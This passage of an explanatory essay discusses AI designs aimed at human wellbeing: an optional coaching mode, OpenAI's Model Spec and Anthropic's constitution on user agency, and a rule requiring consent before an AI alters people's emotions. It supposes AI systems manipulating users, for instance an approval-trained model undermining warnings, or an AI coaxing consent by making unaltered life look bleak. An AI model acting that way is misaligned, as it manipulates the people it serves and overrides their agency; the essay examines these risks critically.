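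Anderson and colleagues answer the worry that such an assistant would be intrusive or preachy by saying that nobody would have to use it. They agree that long-term follow-up threatens privacy, and want companies to collect as little data as possible, and only from volunteers. Some would prefer to add menus and warnings without changing the training, but Anderson and colleagues expect a model trained for approval to keep undermining those additions. They concede that even an optional mode can steer people through its labels and defaults.

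An optional mode would also miss some of the people who need it most, since someone who enjoys constant agreement may not choose a coach. The paper is an argument for building the mode and doesn't provide evidence that users would feel better.

### What developers say they want

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says that it wants its models to maximize pleasure. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency and acting with care. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining under human oversight. Supporting human agency means strengthening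 people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

The new text addresses the gap between what people ask for and what they might want after more thought. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made.

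OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. A model that followed this would not be maximizing anyone's welfare, so it would lack the main reason to rewire people.

Anthropic gives its model Claude more responsibility for people's long-term interests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and should not encourage people to rely on it unless, on reflection, they would endorse doing so. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing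 that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

Asking what people would endorse on reflection is a better test than asking what they enjoy now, but like the other appeals to preferences, it is weak because an AI can change those preferences. Four weeks of using a friendly chatbot made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, so a person's considered view of relying on an AI may depend on how long they have relied on it. OpenAI's rule against acting on predicted decisions protects people if a model predicts wrongly, but it protects them less well if the model changes their minds first.

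These documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

### Requiring consent

Developers could also keep whatever goal they prefer and add a rule that the AI may not alter how people's emotions work without their informed consent. That rule would forbid the electrodes in Bostrom's story, because the sponsor never agreed to them.

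A strong objection to banning all influence on people's feelings or preferences is that it would block treatments people want. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence is the main purpose of a therapy chatbot or an AI tutor. The objection is weaker against a rule that allows treatment with consent, since most people who want relief from depression can ask for it. The difficult cases are people who can't give informed consent, such as young children or patients too ill to understand the choice. In medicine, parents, relatives or courts already decide in many of these cases, and an AI could be required to let them decide too.

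The rule would also be stricter about inducing intense pleasure than about treating illness. A healthy volunteer's consent would be much less informed than a depressed patient's, because doctors can describe how earlier patients fared, but nobody could say what years of intense pleasure would do to the volunteer.

What people consent to can also change with their state. The woman who used her electrode all day sometimes begged for limits on her access and then demanded it back. Following her latest request would have let the device's effect on her determine her access, but holding her to an earlier one would have meant overruling her objections. She could have chosen someone in advance to settle such conflicts, although that person might also decide wrongly.

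A bigger weakness is that the rule leaves the AI's goal unchanged. If an AI would gain from rewiring people, it would also gain from getting them to agree. It could make unaltered life look bleak, or introduce people only to satisfied users. The rule would therefore have to cover how the AI seeks consent, for instance by requiring that independent people explain the choice and that people have time to reconsider.

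The rule would also have to define "emotional machinery." Implanting an electrode clearly alters it, and playing a song presumably does not. A month of conversation that leaves someone less interested in other people is harder to classify. If the rule covered conversation, an AI might need permission to cheer anyone up. If it didn't, a persuasive AI could still change people's feelings a great deal through conversation.

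A consent rule protects only people who already exist. An AI able to create digital minds could not ask for their consent before designing them to feel constant pleasure, so developers would need a separate rule about which minds it may create.
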